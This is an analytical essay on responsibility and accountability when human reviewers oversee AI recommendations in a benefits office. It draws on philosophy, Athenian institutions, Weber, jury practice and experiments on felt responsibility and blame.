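A broader remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned into a philosophical theory in 2018. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains its two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would change if those reasons did. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility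 for it.

Some reasons are close to a single action, such as a driver's reason to brake now, while others are more distant, such as her plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues give the example, from Mecacci, of a self-driving car that responds perfectly to the nearby reasons but not to the distant one. The benefits system could fail in the same way, by correctly detecting every missed appointment but making the same recommendation whether the claimant was in hospital or at the beach. If the law is meant to protect people who have a good excuse, the system's recommendations would not reflect that purpose.

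The office could fail the tracing condition even if everyone in it is competent. Suppose the developers understand the model but know little about benefits law, the manager knows the law but not the model, and the reviewer sees only a summary. Together they may know enough, but no single person understands the system well enough to answer for it.

### Blame for the nearest person

In what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that a reviewer who is there to protect the public can end up protecting the system, because a faulty system may stay in use once she has taken the blame.

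Matthias worried that nobody is responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, while Elish worried that the wrong person receives it. Both problems can arise at a single review desk, because someone can be blamed even when nobody deserves it.

Suppose the system misreads handwritten doctors' letters, a fault that the developers' tests didn't reveal. It recommends stopping the man's benefit, and its summary omits the letter. The reviewer has only 90 seconds, and she approves the recommendation. The manager had followed the supplier's instructions. If all of them did what others could reasonably expect, nobody deserves blame and there is a responsibility gap. Then the man wins his appeal and a newspaper reports the story. The office checks its log to find who approved the decision and gives her a formal warning, which puts her in a moral crumple zone.

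A crumple zone can exist without a gap. If the manager had ignored a memo about handwritten letters, she would deserve blame, but the office might still discipline the reviewer. A gap makes this more tempting, because an office under pressure to name somebody can't name anyone who deserves the blame. Requiring a signature from a reviewer who has too little time or knowledge to decide is therefore a risky way to close a gap.

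### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap doesn't exist or is exaggerated. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton 2026) summarises two of their views. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Peter Königs thinks that writers on the gap haven't specified when it would arise and have overstated the harm it would do. Dog ownership illustrates Tigard's position. An owner apologises and pays for a bite she couldn't have predicted, and few people think such cases leave a gap in responsibility.

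In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) also deny that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the supposed gap reduces to the problem of many hands and of collective agency. If that is right, Thompson's methods apply to AI as they do to any large organisation, and investigators should look harder at who knew what before concluding that nobody is responsible.

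Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), agrees that AI raises a serious challenge about responsibility, but thinks the challenge is an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. In the benefits office, these might include the developers, the manager, the minister and the reviewer. The hard part would be working out what each of them owes the man.

Strict moral answerability, a concept from Baum, Kiener and colleagues, is one explanation of how someone can be responsible for an error she could neither predict nor prevent. A person can owe others an answer without being at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They developed the concept for people who give instructions to AI agents, but it also fits the manager, who could have run a trial with handwritten letters before she switched the system on. The reviewer had far fewer opportunities, so on this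 view she has less to answer for.

The sceptics make it hard to believe that nobody has anything to answer for. But people can have something to answer for without deserving blame, so Matthias could be right that in some cases nobody is to blame, even if Kiener is right that many people are responsible.

### A named reviewer who made no judgement

Walton argues that a person can have control over a decision, and have her name on it, without making the judgement it rests on. His example is a recruiter whose firm has bought a system that ranks applicants by how likely they are to become "high performers". She can override any ranking, and the firm's records show that she approved the shortlist. But neither she nor anyone else at the firm considered what "high performer" should mean. The definition came from the product and the firm's old hiring data.

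Walton distinguishes two gaps. In an attributive gap, nobody is connected closely enough to the outcome to bear responsibility for it. In an answerability gap, many people are connected to the outcome, but none has judged the values and standards on which the decision depends. He thinks meaningful human control can close the attributive gap while leaving the answerability gap open. The recruiter's system responds to the firm's stated reasons and someone understands how it works, so on a natural reading it satisfies both tracking and tracing.

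To close the answerability gap, Walton requires "authorship", by which he means that someone actually exercises judgement on five things:

- what the system is for;
- what counts as a good output;
- whether a particular output has been properly checked;
- whether to act on it;
- whether to stand behind the final result.

Someone else can settle the first two in advance, as long as that person answers for them. The others need fresh judgement each time. Walton contrasts the recruiter with a doctor who uses AI to draft her notes. The doctor works to standards her profession set and she adopted when she joined it, compares each draft with what happened in the consultation, and signs it. She can do this quickly and still be the author of the decision.

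This lets a benefits office do better than Walton's firm. If parliament decided that claimants with "good cause" should keep their payments, it chose that standard publicly and can answer for it. But the system may have learned to predict whether past officials would have stopped a payment, which isn't the same as whether the claimant had good cause. Someone should have decided whether that prediction was an acceptable guide to good cause. If the office merely accepted the supplier's settings, the reviewer can't make up for that by examining each file more closely, although she may notice the problem and report it.

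Walton's essay is an unreviewed preprint, and he founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. A practical objection to his standard is that a thoughtful approval and a thoughtless one can leave the same entry in the log, so an investigator would have to question the reviewer or look for indirect evidence, such as which documents she opened. Walton also accepts that a system for ranking support requests may use a good definition of urgency and still lack an author. Someone who cares mainly about results may wonder what is missing. The best answer is that nobody is checking whether the definition is still good.

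Walton adds that blame for a decision without an author tends to fall on the most junior and replaceable person, because she is least able to resist it. The office can then dismiss her, replace her and leave the system unchanged. In Elish's account the operator has too little control, whereas Walton's recruiter has plenty but doesn't use it to judge. If Walton is right, being interchangeable could make a reviewer more likely to be blamed. His argument makes this plausible, but he supports it with one imagined case. Experiments and case records could test this prediction.

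### Who could have prevented the outcome?

Suppose the benefits office needs two reviewers' approval to stop a payment. If both approve a wrong decision, each could have prevented it and each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, asked whether an organisation can avoid this by changing how it makes decisions.

They represent a decision as a tree. At each fork one person chooses a branch, and every path ends in an outcome, such as "stop" or "continue". Their definitions are as follows:

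- A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, she had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did.
- A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if at least one path ends with two or more people responsible.
- A dictator is someone who can guarantee each of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.
- A procedure is an "elected dictatorship" if every path includes a point at which somebody is a dictator from there on.

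The model assumes that people act in turn, that each of them knows every earlier choice, and that the choices alone determine the outcome. It leaves out secret ballots and other simultaneous decisions.

Naumov and Tao proved that any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The argument is roughly that if an early participant could have ruled out an outcome, and a later one chose it despite having an alternative, both could have prevented it. A procedure avoids this only if early participants can't rule anything out, which leaves every option to whoever decides last. So if several people each keep a real share of the decision, responsibility will sometimes be diffused.

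An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion, so the reverse does not hold. In the paper's simplified version of the US Constitution, Congress can kill a bill or pass it over the President's veto, which makes Congress a dictator by these definitions. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for its failure.

The definitions give some surprising results in the benefits office:

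| Rule | What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | She stops the benefit | The reviewer |
| Two reviewers must approve a stop | Both approve, and the benefit stops | Both reviewers |
| Two reviewers must approve a stop | The first refuses, and the benefit continues | Nobody |
| If the first reviewer refuses, a second decides | The first approves, and the benefit stops | Nobody |

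When one reviewer decides alone, she is the only person at the desk who counts as responsible. This holds even if software picks her at random from the 20, because whoever it picks has full power to decide. Being interchangeable doesn't diffuse responsibility in this sense, but adding a second signature does. The definition covers only what she had the power to do, so it leaves out the 90 seconds and the missing doctor's letter. A manager who used it to assign blame could put her in a moral crumple zone.

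When stopping a benefit takes two approvals and the first reviewer refuses, nobody counts as responsible for the benefit continuing, even if it should have stopped. The first reviewer couldn't have guaranteed that the benefit would stop, because her colleague might have refused, and her colleague never saw the file. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the same pattern in US states where a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither counts as responsible. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that the board is responsible in another sense, because its refusal guaranteed the execution, and most people would probably agree.

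The table's last row is a formal version of "someone else would have done it". The first reviewer couldn't have guaranteed that the man would keep his benefit, since a colleague might have stopped it after she refused. By this definition she isn't responsible, although her click counts as a cause under Thompson's adjusted test. The definition comes from the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with cases in which a backup would have ensured the same result. His objection applies to the reviewer, since having a colleague who might also have stopped the benefit doesn't seem to make her any less responsible for her approval.

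The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing procedures than for assigning blame. It also doesn't show that diffusion is always bad. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of wrong recommendations to stop a benefit, one reviewer would let 40% through and two in a row only 16%. A claimant might accept having two responsible people in exchange for fewer errors, though the gain would shrink if each reviewer relied on the other to be careful. Three reviewers voting secretly would avoid diffusion, but only because none of them could guarantee the result and so none would count as responsible for it.

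### How much the system asks of the reviewer

Chiodo and colleagues classify review set-ups by how far the result depends on the reviewer. They borrow the idea of an "oracle machine" from the theory of computation, where it means a program that can pause to ask an outside source a question and then continue with the answer. In human review, the person is the outside source. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, which excludes questions asked only for show.

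In *trivial monitoring*, the system sends the reviewer no real queries, and she can only let it finish or halt it. In a single *endpoint action*, the system does its work and then sends her one real query, and her answer becomes the output. In *involved interaction*, the system sends her more than one real query, perhaps an unlimited number, and uses her answers as it works. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, let her choose from several, or plan the trip with her from the beginning. A benefits system could similarly give the reviewer only approve and halt buttons, have her choose between paying, cutting and stopping a benefit, or use her answers about the evidence before it recommends anything.

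It can be hard to tell which type an office has. Chiodo and colleagues don't count halting the process as an output. But if a reviewer halts a recommendation to stop a benefit and the payments continue, the claimant has received a favourable decision. The same button could therefore count as monitoring in terms of the software, or as an endpoint action in terms of its effect on the claimant. An auditor should look at what happens to the claimant.

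Counting questions can also mislead. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. In principle, a system could list them all and let the reviewer pick one, which would turn the exchange into an endpoint action. Nobody could read such a list, so two set-ups can be equivalent in theory but very different in practice for the reviewer, as Chiodo and colleagues themselves note.

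They favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the system is doing and lets the reviewer influence it. But they claim that frequent exchanges between the reviewer and the system, while making the decision easier to explain, unavoidably make it harder to attribute to anyone.

Suppose the reviewer has to tell the system whether the man's hospital letter is genuine, whether it covers the date of his appointment, and whether the appointments he missed last year are relevant. She answers yes, no and yes, and the system recommends stopping his benefit. She misread the letter, which did cover the date. People can learn much more from the log of her answers than from a single click. But her answer about last year, and the weight the developers gave it, may also have affected the recommendation. With an endpoint action, the log would show clearly who stopped the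 benefit but little about why.

Chiodo and colleagues argue for this trade-off but don't formally prove it, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. If the office keeps the exact version of the software, it can rerun the case with one answer changed. Three yes-or-no answers give only eight combinations, so it could try them all. If the system recommends continuing the benefit once the answer about the date is corrected, the misreading made a difference. Rerunning the case is harder when a changed answer brings up a question that nobody answered at the time, or when the system's output varies from run to run. A rerun also can't show whether the reviewer was careless or had too little time to read the letter properly.

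## Political offices with replaceable holders

Governments had replaceable officials long before AI, so their history can help test whether people in interchangeable roles still answer individually for what they do. Ministers mostly answer for the work of modern civil servants. In ancient Athens, magistrates had to answer in person, even though most were chosen by lottery. Jurors don't answer to anyone for their verdicts, yet several countries leave their most serious criminal cases to them.

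### The official and the politician

Weber argued in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* that officials and politicians are responsible in opposite ways. An official may object to an order he thinks wrong, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A political leader bears "exclusive personal responsibility" for what he does and cannot pass it on.

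In the benefits office, a reviewer who thinks the rule on missed appointments is unjust would tell her manager and then apply it, and the minister would defend the rule in parliament. Arendt would have objected that a reviewer who applies the rule supports it. But if all 20 reviewers followed their own consciences, a claimant's income would depend on which reviewer opened his file.

Weber also described systems in which officials owe their posts to a party. In France, people used to bring every kind of request to their local deputy, and ministers had to listen to him, especially if he belonged to their majority. In the United States, a new president could replace hundreds of thousands of officials, down to the mail carriers. Weber contrasted these systems with a trained civil service that administers impartially.

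The contrast supports an argument for interchangeable reviewers, although Weber didn't put it this way. If any trained official would decide a case the same way, the claimant doesn't need a friend in the office. But the American mail carriers were replaceable too, so replaceability alone doesn't protect citizens from favouritism. Replacing officials makes an office more impartial if the replacements must be trained and follow the same rules, but more pliable if they need only the boss's approval. A reviewer whose contract ends if she overrides the system too often likewise depends on her employer's approval.

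AI review fits Weber's division of labour badly in two ways. First, Weber's official defers to the orders of a superior who can answer for them, but an AI system only makes recommendations, and the office employs the reviewer to disagree when they are wrong. If she approves a recommendation she doubts, she is neglecting her instructions. Second, the minister who answers in parliament may know very little about the decision. Weber observed that in routine business the head of a division had more power than the minister, partly because he was much better informed. With an AI system, a supplier outside the government may hold some of that knowledge.

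### Ethics sinks and who designs them

An official who follows the rules carries little or no blame for the result. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) treat this as part of a bargain in which officials give up discretion in return for job security and less responsibility. The bargain is acceptable as long as somebody else takes on the responsibility, which in a democracy should ultimately rest with elected politicians.

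Schmitz and Bryson define an "ethics sink" as a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they treat something as a responsible agent when it can't be one. Suppose the benefits office writes to the man, "The system has decided to stop your payments," and everyone accepts this as an answer. The letter gives him something to blame, so he is less likely to ask who chose the system or set the quota.

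Schmitz and Bryson argue that the AI system can't be responsible because accountability relies on penalties that people reliably want to avoid, such as losing a job or their liberty. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties but can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. They see as little point in calling this accountability as in saying that someone who swats a fly has held it responsible.

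They deny that ethics sinks are a necessary result of bringing AI into a bureaucracy. A digital system may keep a complete record that nobody can alter, or no record at all, depending on what the buyer asked for. Their framework has three requirements:

- There must be clear and just lines of accountability that lead to people. Each of those people needs both discretion and something to lose; someone in a moral crumple zone has only the second.
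- People must be able to verify that the system works correctly. They needn't understand its inner workings. If an AI highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both documents and see whether it is right.
- The office should use AI only where it doesn't weaken the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

The third requirement counts against some kinds of interchangeable review. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that an office is stable partly because its staff have different moral outlooks and correct one another. One reviewer might be quick to notice hardship and another to notice fraud. Uniformity makes officials impartial, but an office that trains all 20 reviewers to respond identically to a single system's recommendations has fewer people likely to notice when a policy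 is going wrong.

Schmitz and Bryson show that an office could avoid ethics sinks, but not how many do. They are also too optimistic about verification, which they consider always feasible if the office works from readable laws and produces readable results. Reading both documents may take ten minutes when the reviewer has only 90 seconds. If the system predicts that a claimant will find work within a year, nobody at the desk can verify the prediction. But if ethics sinks result from design, the people who chose the design bear responsibility for it, and Schmitz and Bryson want such designs to count as evidently negligent.

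### How Athens held its officials to account

Athens made its officials much more replaceable than a modern civil service does. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his students wrote in the 320s BC, describes the rules in detail, but this can't establish how consistently the city enforced them.

Athens filled nearly all routine posts by lot, including those of market inspectors, auditors and prison officials. It elected its generals and a few other officials, such as the military treasurer. Aristotle often explains the use of lots as a precaution against corruption. For example, local districts had been selling posts, so the city moved the draw for most of those posts to the larger tribes. A jury drawn by lot took over decisions about public buildings because people thought the Council had shown favouritism. Offices that assign files at random also do so to prevent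 corruption and favouritism.

Athenian officials usually served for a year, and a citizen could hold most civil posts only once in his life. The president of the Council's presiding committee kept the state seal and the keys to the treasuries for one night and one day, and could never hold the post again. Military commanders could serve any number of times, which suggests that the Athenians gave more weight to experience where mistakes could lose a war.

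Every Athenian magistrate, whether elected or drawn by lot, had to pass a scrutiny before taking office. Examiners asked candidates for the highest posts who their parents and grandfathers were, where their family tomb was, and whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and had done their military service. They then invited accusations from anyone present. These questions tested a man's standing as a citizen, not his skill, so they are a poor model for choosing reviewers, who need to show that they can spot errors.

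The checks continued during the term. Roughly every five weeks, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duty, and auditors from the Council examined their accounts. After the term, everyone who had held any office submitted accounts to a further board of auditors. If a jury convicted a magistrate of embezzlement or bribery, he repaid ten times the sum. Even after a magistrate passed his audit, citizens had three days to accuse him. An examiner sat in the marketplace beside the statue of his tribe's hero, and an accuser wrote on a whitened tablet his own name, the magistrate's name, the alleged offence and the penalty he wanted.

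These magistrates were replaceable, and each was also individually accountable in Bovens's sense because he faced a forum that could question and punish him. Replaceability and individual accountability are therefore compatible, at least in the rules. It helped that everyone knew who had held each post, whereas the benefits office's log lists only "reviewer 14".

The public arbitrators had a job much closer to queue review. They were men of about sixty who settled private disputes over more than ten drachmas. The city assigned their cases by lot, and each had to complete the cases he drew. A party who disliked the decision could appeal to a jury. A party who thought the arbitrator had treated him unjustly could also complain to the whole board of arbitrators, which could strip the arbitrator of his civil rights, though he could appeal. The city thus judged the decision separately from the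 arbitrator's conduct. A benefits office could likewise correct a wrong decision without assuming that the reviewer was at fault.

When a party appealed, the arbitrator sealed the evidence in two urns, one for each side, and attached his written decision. The jury could consider nothing else, so it judged the case on the evidence the arbitrator had seen. The equivalent today would be a log of exactly what was on the reviewer's screen, which would show whether the doctor's letter was missing.

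Athens also held individuals responsible for decisions that thousands of people had made together. A citizen who proposed a decree could be prosecuted for an illegal proposal, for instance if the Council had not considered it first, even though the Assembly had voted for it. In the benefits office, the system may propose each decision, but nobody can prosecute it, so the nearest equivalent to the proposer is the person who authorised the rule or the confidence threshold behind the recommendation.

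Making names public did not have the same effect everywhere. Weber discussed whether German journalists would become more responsible if they gave up their customary anonymity, and pointed to wartime newspapers that had hired well-known writers to write under their own names. Some of these papers were notoriously the worst scandal sheets, and the names mainly increased their sales. In Athens, by contrast, a named proposer could be taken to court. An office that puts reviewers' names on its letters without giving anyone the power to question them should expect little improvement.

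The number of decisions is the main obstacle to copying the Athenian audit. A reviewer who handles 300 files a day for 220 days makes 66,000 decisions a year. If auditors rechecked 10% of them at five minutes each, her audit would take 550 hours, and an office with 20 reviewers would need about seven full-time auditors. The audit could still help identify reviewers who approve files unread. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors would miss about 53 in her sample, compared with 132 for a colleague who approves everything unread. This assumes that the auditors recognise every error and that the log records who made each decision.

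Athenian magistrates also had more power than reviewers and worked in view of the people they governed. A market inspector dealt with traders who knew him and could accuse him. A claimant who has never met the reviewer can describe the outcome but not her conduct. Open accusation could be abused, and Aristotle mentions prosecutions for blackmail and complaints against professional accusers. It can also distort decisions, because if claimants complain when the office wrongly stops a payment but nobody complains when it wrongly continues one, a reviewer who fears complaints has a reason to keep paying.

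### Why juries can do without individual accountability

Athenian jurors were as replaceable as the magistrates, but the city didn't hold them to account for their verdicts. Each carried a boxwood ticket with his name, so officials knew who was serving. After the speeches he received two bronze ballots, one with a hollow stem and one with a solid stem. He hid the stems with his fingers so that nobody could tell how he voted, and dropped one ballot into the urn that counted. Aristotle describes penalties for serving without being qualified, but none for reaching the wrong verdict.

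Juries in England and the United States likewise usually give a verdict without reasons, and the law doesn't punish jurors for getting it wrong. But a trial has other protections that the review queue lacks, so accepting this arrangement in a murder trial doesn't by itself justify the benefits office's use of anonymous reviewers.

Juries guard against corruption partly by having many members. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whom Johann Laux quotes in his work on AI oversight, wrote that by using twelve jurors instead of one "we institutionalize distrust that some jurors are corruptible". The Athenians used hundreds, and assigned them to courts by lot on the day so that nobody could pack a court with his friends. The secret ballot also depends on having many jurors, because each vote is hidden among the others. When a reviewer decides alone, hiding her name conceals the only person who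 could explain the decision.

Jury trials are also public. Jurors keep their reasons to themselves, but anyone can hear the evidence and the arguments on both sides. The man who lost his benefit had no chance to speak before the reviewer decided, and he can't see what was on her screen.

Modern jurors also deliberate, so a juror may have to answer to eleven others for her view even if she never explains it in public. Athenian jurors voted right after the speeches, without formal discussion, so their system relied more on numbers and secrecy. Today a convicted defendant can usually appeal, often by arguing that the judge made a legal error. In Athens the jury was the final court of appeal from decisions by the Council and many magistrates.

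Finally, other people at a trial answer for their part in it. The Athenian accuser put his name to the charge, and a modern judge gives reasons for rulings on the law. Jurors can be exempt from answering for theirs partly because they don't choose the charge, write the law or decide what evidence to admit. Reviewers don't choose the system or the quota either, but this excuses them in the same way only if the people who do can be questioned.

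An Athenian court heard one public case a day, usually before about 500 jurors. A file in the benefits office takes one three-hundredth of a reviewer's day, so the Athenian case took about 150,000 times as much of people's time. No benefits office could match that, but it could copy how Athens adjusted its effort to the stakes. The reviewer now spends the same 90 seconds on a small adjustment as on a decision to stop someone's whole income. In Athens, officials alone decided disputes of up to ten drachmas. When a party appealed from an arbitrator, 201 jurors heard the case if it involved up to 1,000 drachmas, and 401 if it involved more. The most important public cases went to 1,500 jurors. The water-clock that timed the first speech held ten gallons for disputes over more than 5,000 drachmas and five for those under 1,000.

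The Athenians had a disability benefit of their own. Poor citizens who were too disabled to work appeared before the Council, whose 500 members were also chosen by lot, and the Council decided whether they qualified. Those who did received two obols a day, compared with the three a juror earned for a day in court.

### Designing oversight around distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies the thinking behind juries and elections to the oversight of AI. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Regular elections and independent courts, for example, exist because the people in power may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux expects the people who oversee AI to fail in the same two ways, because they lack the necessary skills or have the wrong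 incentives, which may be as simple as boredom or too little time.

He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. The 20 reviewers are first-degree overseers, while auditors and appeal bodies are second-degree ones. He then proposes six principles:

- *Justification:* an institution should justify its use of AI and show that its overseers are competent.
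- *Periodical mandates:* auditors should serve for limited periods.
- *Collective decisions:* several people should decide together, to guard against one person's bad motives or mistakes.
- *Limited competence of institutions:* oversight bodies should have limited powers and check one another.
- *Justiciability and accountability:* people should be able to appeal, and perhaps to sue overseers who fail through intent or negligence.
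- *Transparency:* the public should know how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether a person is really involved.

Periodical mandates resemble the short terms of Athenian magistrates, but Laux recommends them only for second-degree overseers. An external auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business may judge it leniently, and a fixed term reduces that temptation. A reviewer who receives random files from strangers has few such relationships, so there is little reason to rotate her on these grounds. Rotation also loses expertise. Laux therefore suggests combining some rotation of auditors with a minimum standard of competence, whereas Athens let amateurs fill most civil posts.

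Collective decisions could apply to the reviewers themselves. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux examined required two people to confirm the results of certain biometric identification systems, without explaining why two were better than one. He argues that two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling judgements and that a third should join them. He also warns that the result depends on the voting rule. To see how much, suppose that each reviewer objects to 60% of wrong recommendations and to 5% of correct ones, and that their errors are independent:

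| Who can block a recommendation | Wrong recommendations blocked | Correct recommendations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 5% |
| A majority of three reviewers | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three reviewers | 93.6% | 14.3% |

A majority vote mostly prevents unnecessary objections and catches few additional errors. Letting any reviewer block a recommendation catches far more errors, but it would also hold up about 42 of the 294 correct recommendations in a batch of 300. Either arrangement requires three times as many staff or leaves each reviewer a third of the time per file.

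The three reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent when they all see the same recommendation and the same incomplete summary. Majority voting can also do worse than a single reviewer. If automation bias reduced each reviewer's catch rate to 40%, a majority of three would catch only 35.2%, even with independent errors. Laux notes that groups can amplify their members' mistakes. The office could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own views before they see the recommendation or each other's answers, though this would take longer.

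The content-review system at Meta, which owns Facebook, illustrates how a group can correct decisions afterwards. Software and human moderators decide which posts to remove, and users can appeal to an Oversight Board, which hears cases in panels of five people from varied backgrounds. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the partly automated system had removed. Such a panel can give a disputed case the time that the original reviewer lacked, but it helps only people whose cases reach it.

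Laux expects all the principles that apply to a given overseer to improve incentives, but he is less sure about their effect on competence. He bases these expectations on reasoning, and he wants institutions to test how overseers perform. Such tests need a standard for a good decision. An office can plant a payslip that contradicts the claimant's declared income and count how many reviewers notice. Scoring a reviewer's judgement of "good cause" is much harder, because the people who set the test may disagree about the answer.

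## Experiments on felt responsibility, blame and care in checking

Experimenters can avoid disputes about what counts as "good cause" by choosing tasks with a definite answer, such as whether a drone crashes or whether a circuit board has a crack. They can then change one feature of the reviewer's situation, such as how many options she has or whether a colleague has already looked, and measure the effect.

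Feeling responsible, being blamed and checking carefully can each occur without the others. A reviewer may feel fully responsible and still miss an error, or be blamed for a decision in which she felt she had no say. Most of the experiments measure only one or two of the three. None compares a replaceable reviewer with one who keeps her own cases, but they test conditions that often come with interchangeable review, such as few options, little personal feedback and colleagues who check the same thing.

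### Feeling responsible when the options run out

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, recruited 280 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone and analysed results from 274. Each participant watched ten videos. Thirty seconds into each, an alarm sounded because the drone had run into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

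A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, which left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

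People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had known less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options.

The one-option group could still reject the remaining action, but doing so couldn't save the drone, and across all groups participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this kind of alternative a pseudo-choice. In the benefits office, rejecting a recommendation to stop a payment is a real choice if the claimant then keeps his money, but a pseudo-choice if a manager routinely reinstates whatever the reviewer rejects.

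The one-option group felt less responsible, but it rated the developer's responsibility about the same as the other groups did. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper reports a difference between the groups with one and six options, while its abstract reports no change. Participants were not asked about the company operating the drone, which they might have held partly responsible. Still, the ratings of the developer count against the assumption that when a reviewer feels less responsible, someone further up must feel more responsible.

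The group with one option also made the most accurate decisions, but this is weak evidence of how carefully they looked, because for nine flights the only action they could select was the right one. Participants with a real choice made mistakes and so had crashes of their own to feel responsible for, while the one-option group had hardly any crashes before the tenth flight. Some of the difference in felt responsibility may come from these earlier mistakes and crashes rather than from the number of options.

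Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, yet people who had been choosing among several actions still felt responsible. If people feel more responsible when they appear to have a choice, an office could make its reviewers feel more responsible by adding buttons that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against this. Their participants were novices with nothing at stake, so a reviewer who has stopped hundreds of real payments may feel differently.

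### Who gets the blame in a team with an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked how people divide responsibility when a team makes a mistake and nobody knows which member caused it. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. In half of the teams a person worked with an AI system, and in the other half with a colleague. An internal investigation then found that the team had made an error. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an equal split.

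Some participants imagined being on the team, while others judged an employee they had read about. The table gives the average share they assigned to this person.

| Study | Whom participants judged | Error | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | An employee | Falsified client information | 65 | 51 |
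| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | An employee | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, the person received 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Nyilasy and colleagues stress that the effect appeared even when people judged themselves, although people usually try to shift blame and an AI would have been easy to blame.

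In the first study, participants accepted, on average, much less than half of the responsibility when their teammate was a human, and still slightly less than half when it was an AI. Their answers also varied more with an AI teammate (a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with 24 for a human teammate), which suggests that people disagree about how much an AI can be blamed.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they see the person as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In the second study, participants rated the person as more autonomous than the AI, and in the statistical analysis this accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted, leaving about 7 unexplained. The evidence is also indirect, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility,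 and some may have chosen ratings that justified their first answer. Later studies found no support for two rival explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people hold the AI less responsible because they think it has no mind.

The biggest limitation is the slider, which covered only the two team members. Participants who blamed the bank's management or the AI's supplier could not say so, and may have moved the slider towards the employee simply because the employee was the only human available. The studies also used imagined errors in a single industry, and the researchers did not preregister them, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

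### How a reviewer can feel less responsible and get more blame

Working with an AI could make people feel less responsible in the drone experiment, but in the bank studies it made them seem more responsible, even to themselves. These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Faas and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of AI and varied how much freedom it left them. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human teammate with an AI but said little about how much freedom the employee had.

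Both findings fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. The bank employee seems freer than her AI teammate, so she receives more of the responsibility. The drone overseer with only one selectable action has virtually no freedom and feels less responsible. If this is right, the bank employee's extra share of responsibility should shrink when participants learn that she could only click "approve". Neither group of researchers tested this.

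The scales also differ. A participant could rate herself, the AI and the developer all as highly responsible on the seven-point scales, but on the slider, any points she took from the AI went to the person.

Faas and colleagues measured how reviewers feel, while the bank studies by Nyilasy and colleagues measured how outsiders blame them and, often, how participants judged themselves. In the fourth bank study, outsiders assigned the employee 64 points of blame when her teammate was an AI, while people who imagined being in her place accepted 56. With a human teammate, the figures were 55 and 45. Outsiders therefore blamed the employee 8 to 10 points more than people imagining themselves in her place did, whether the teammate was an AI or a human.

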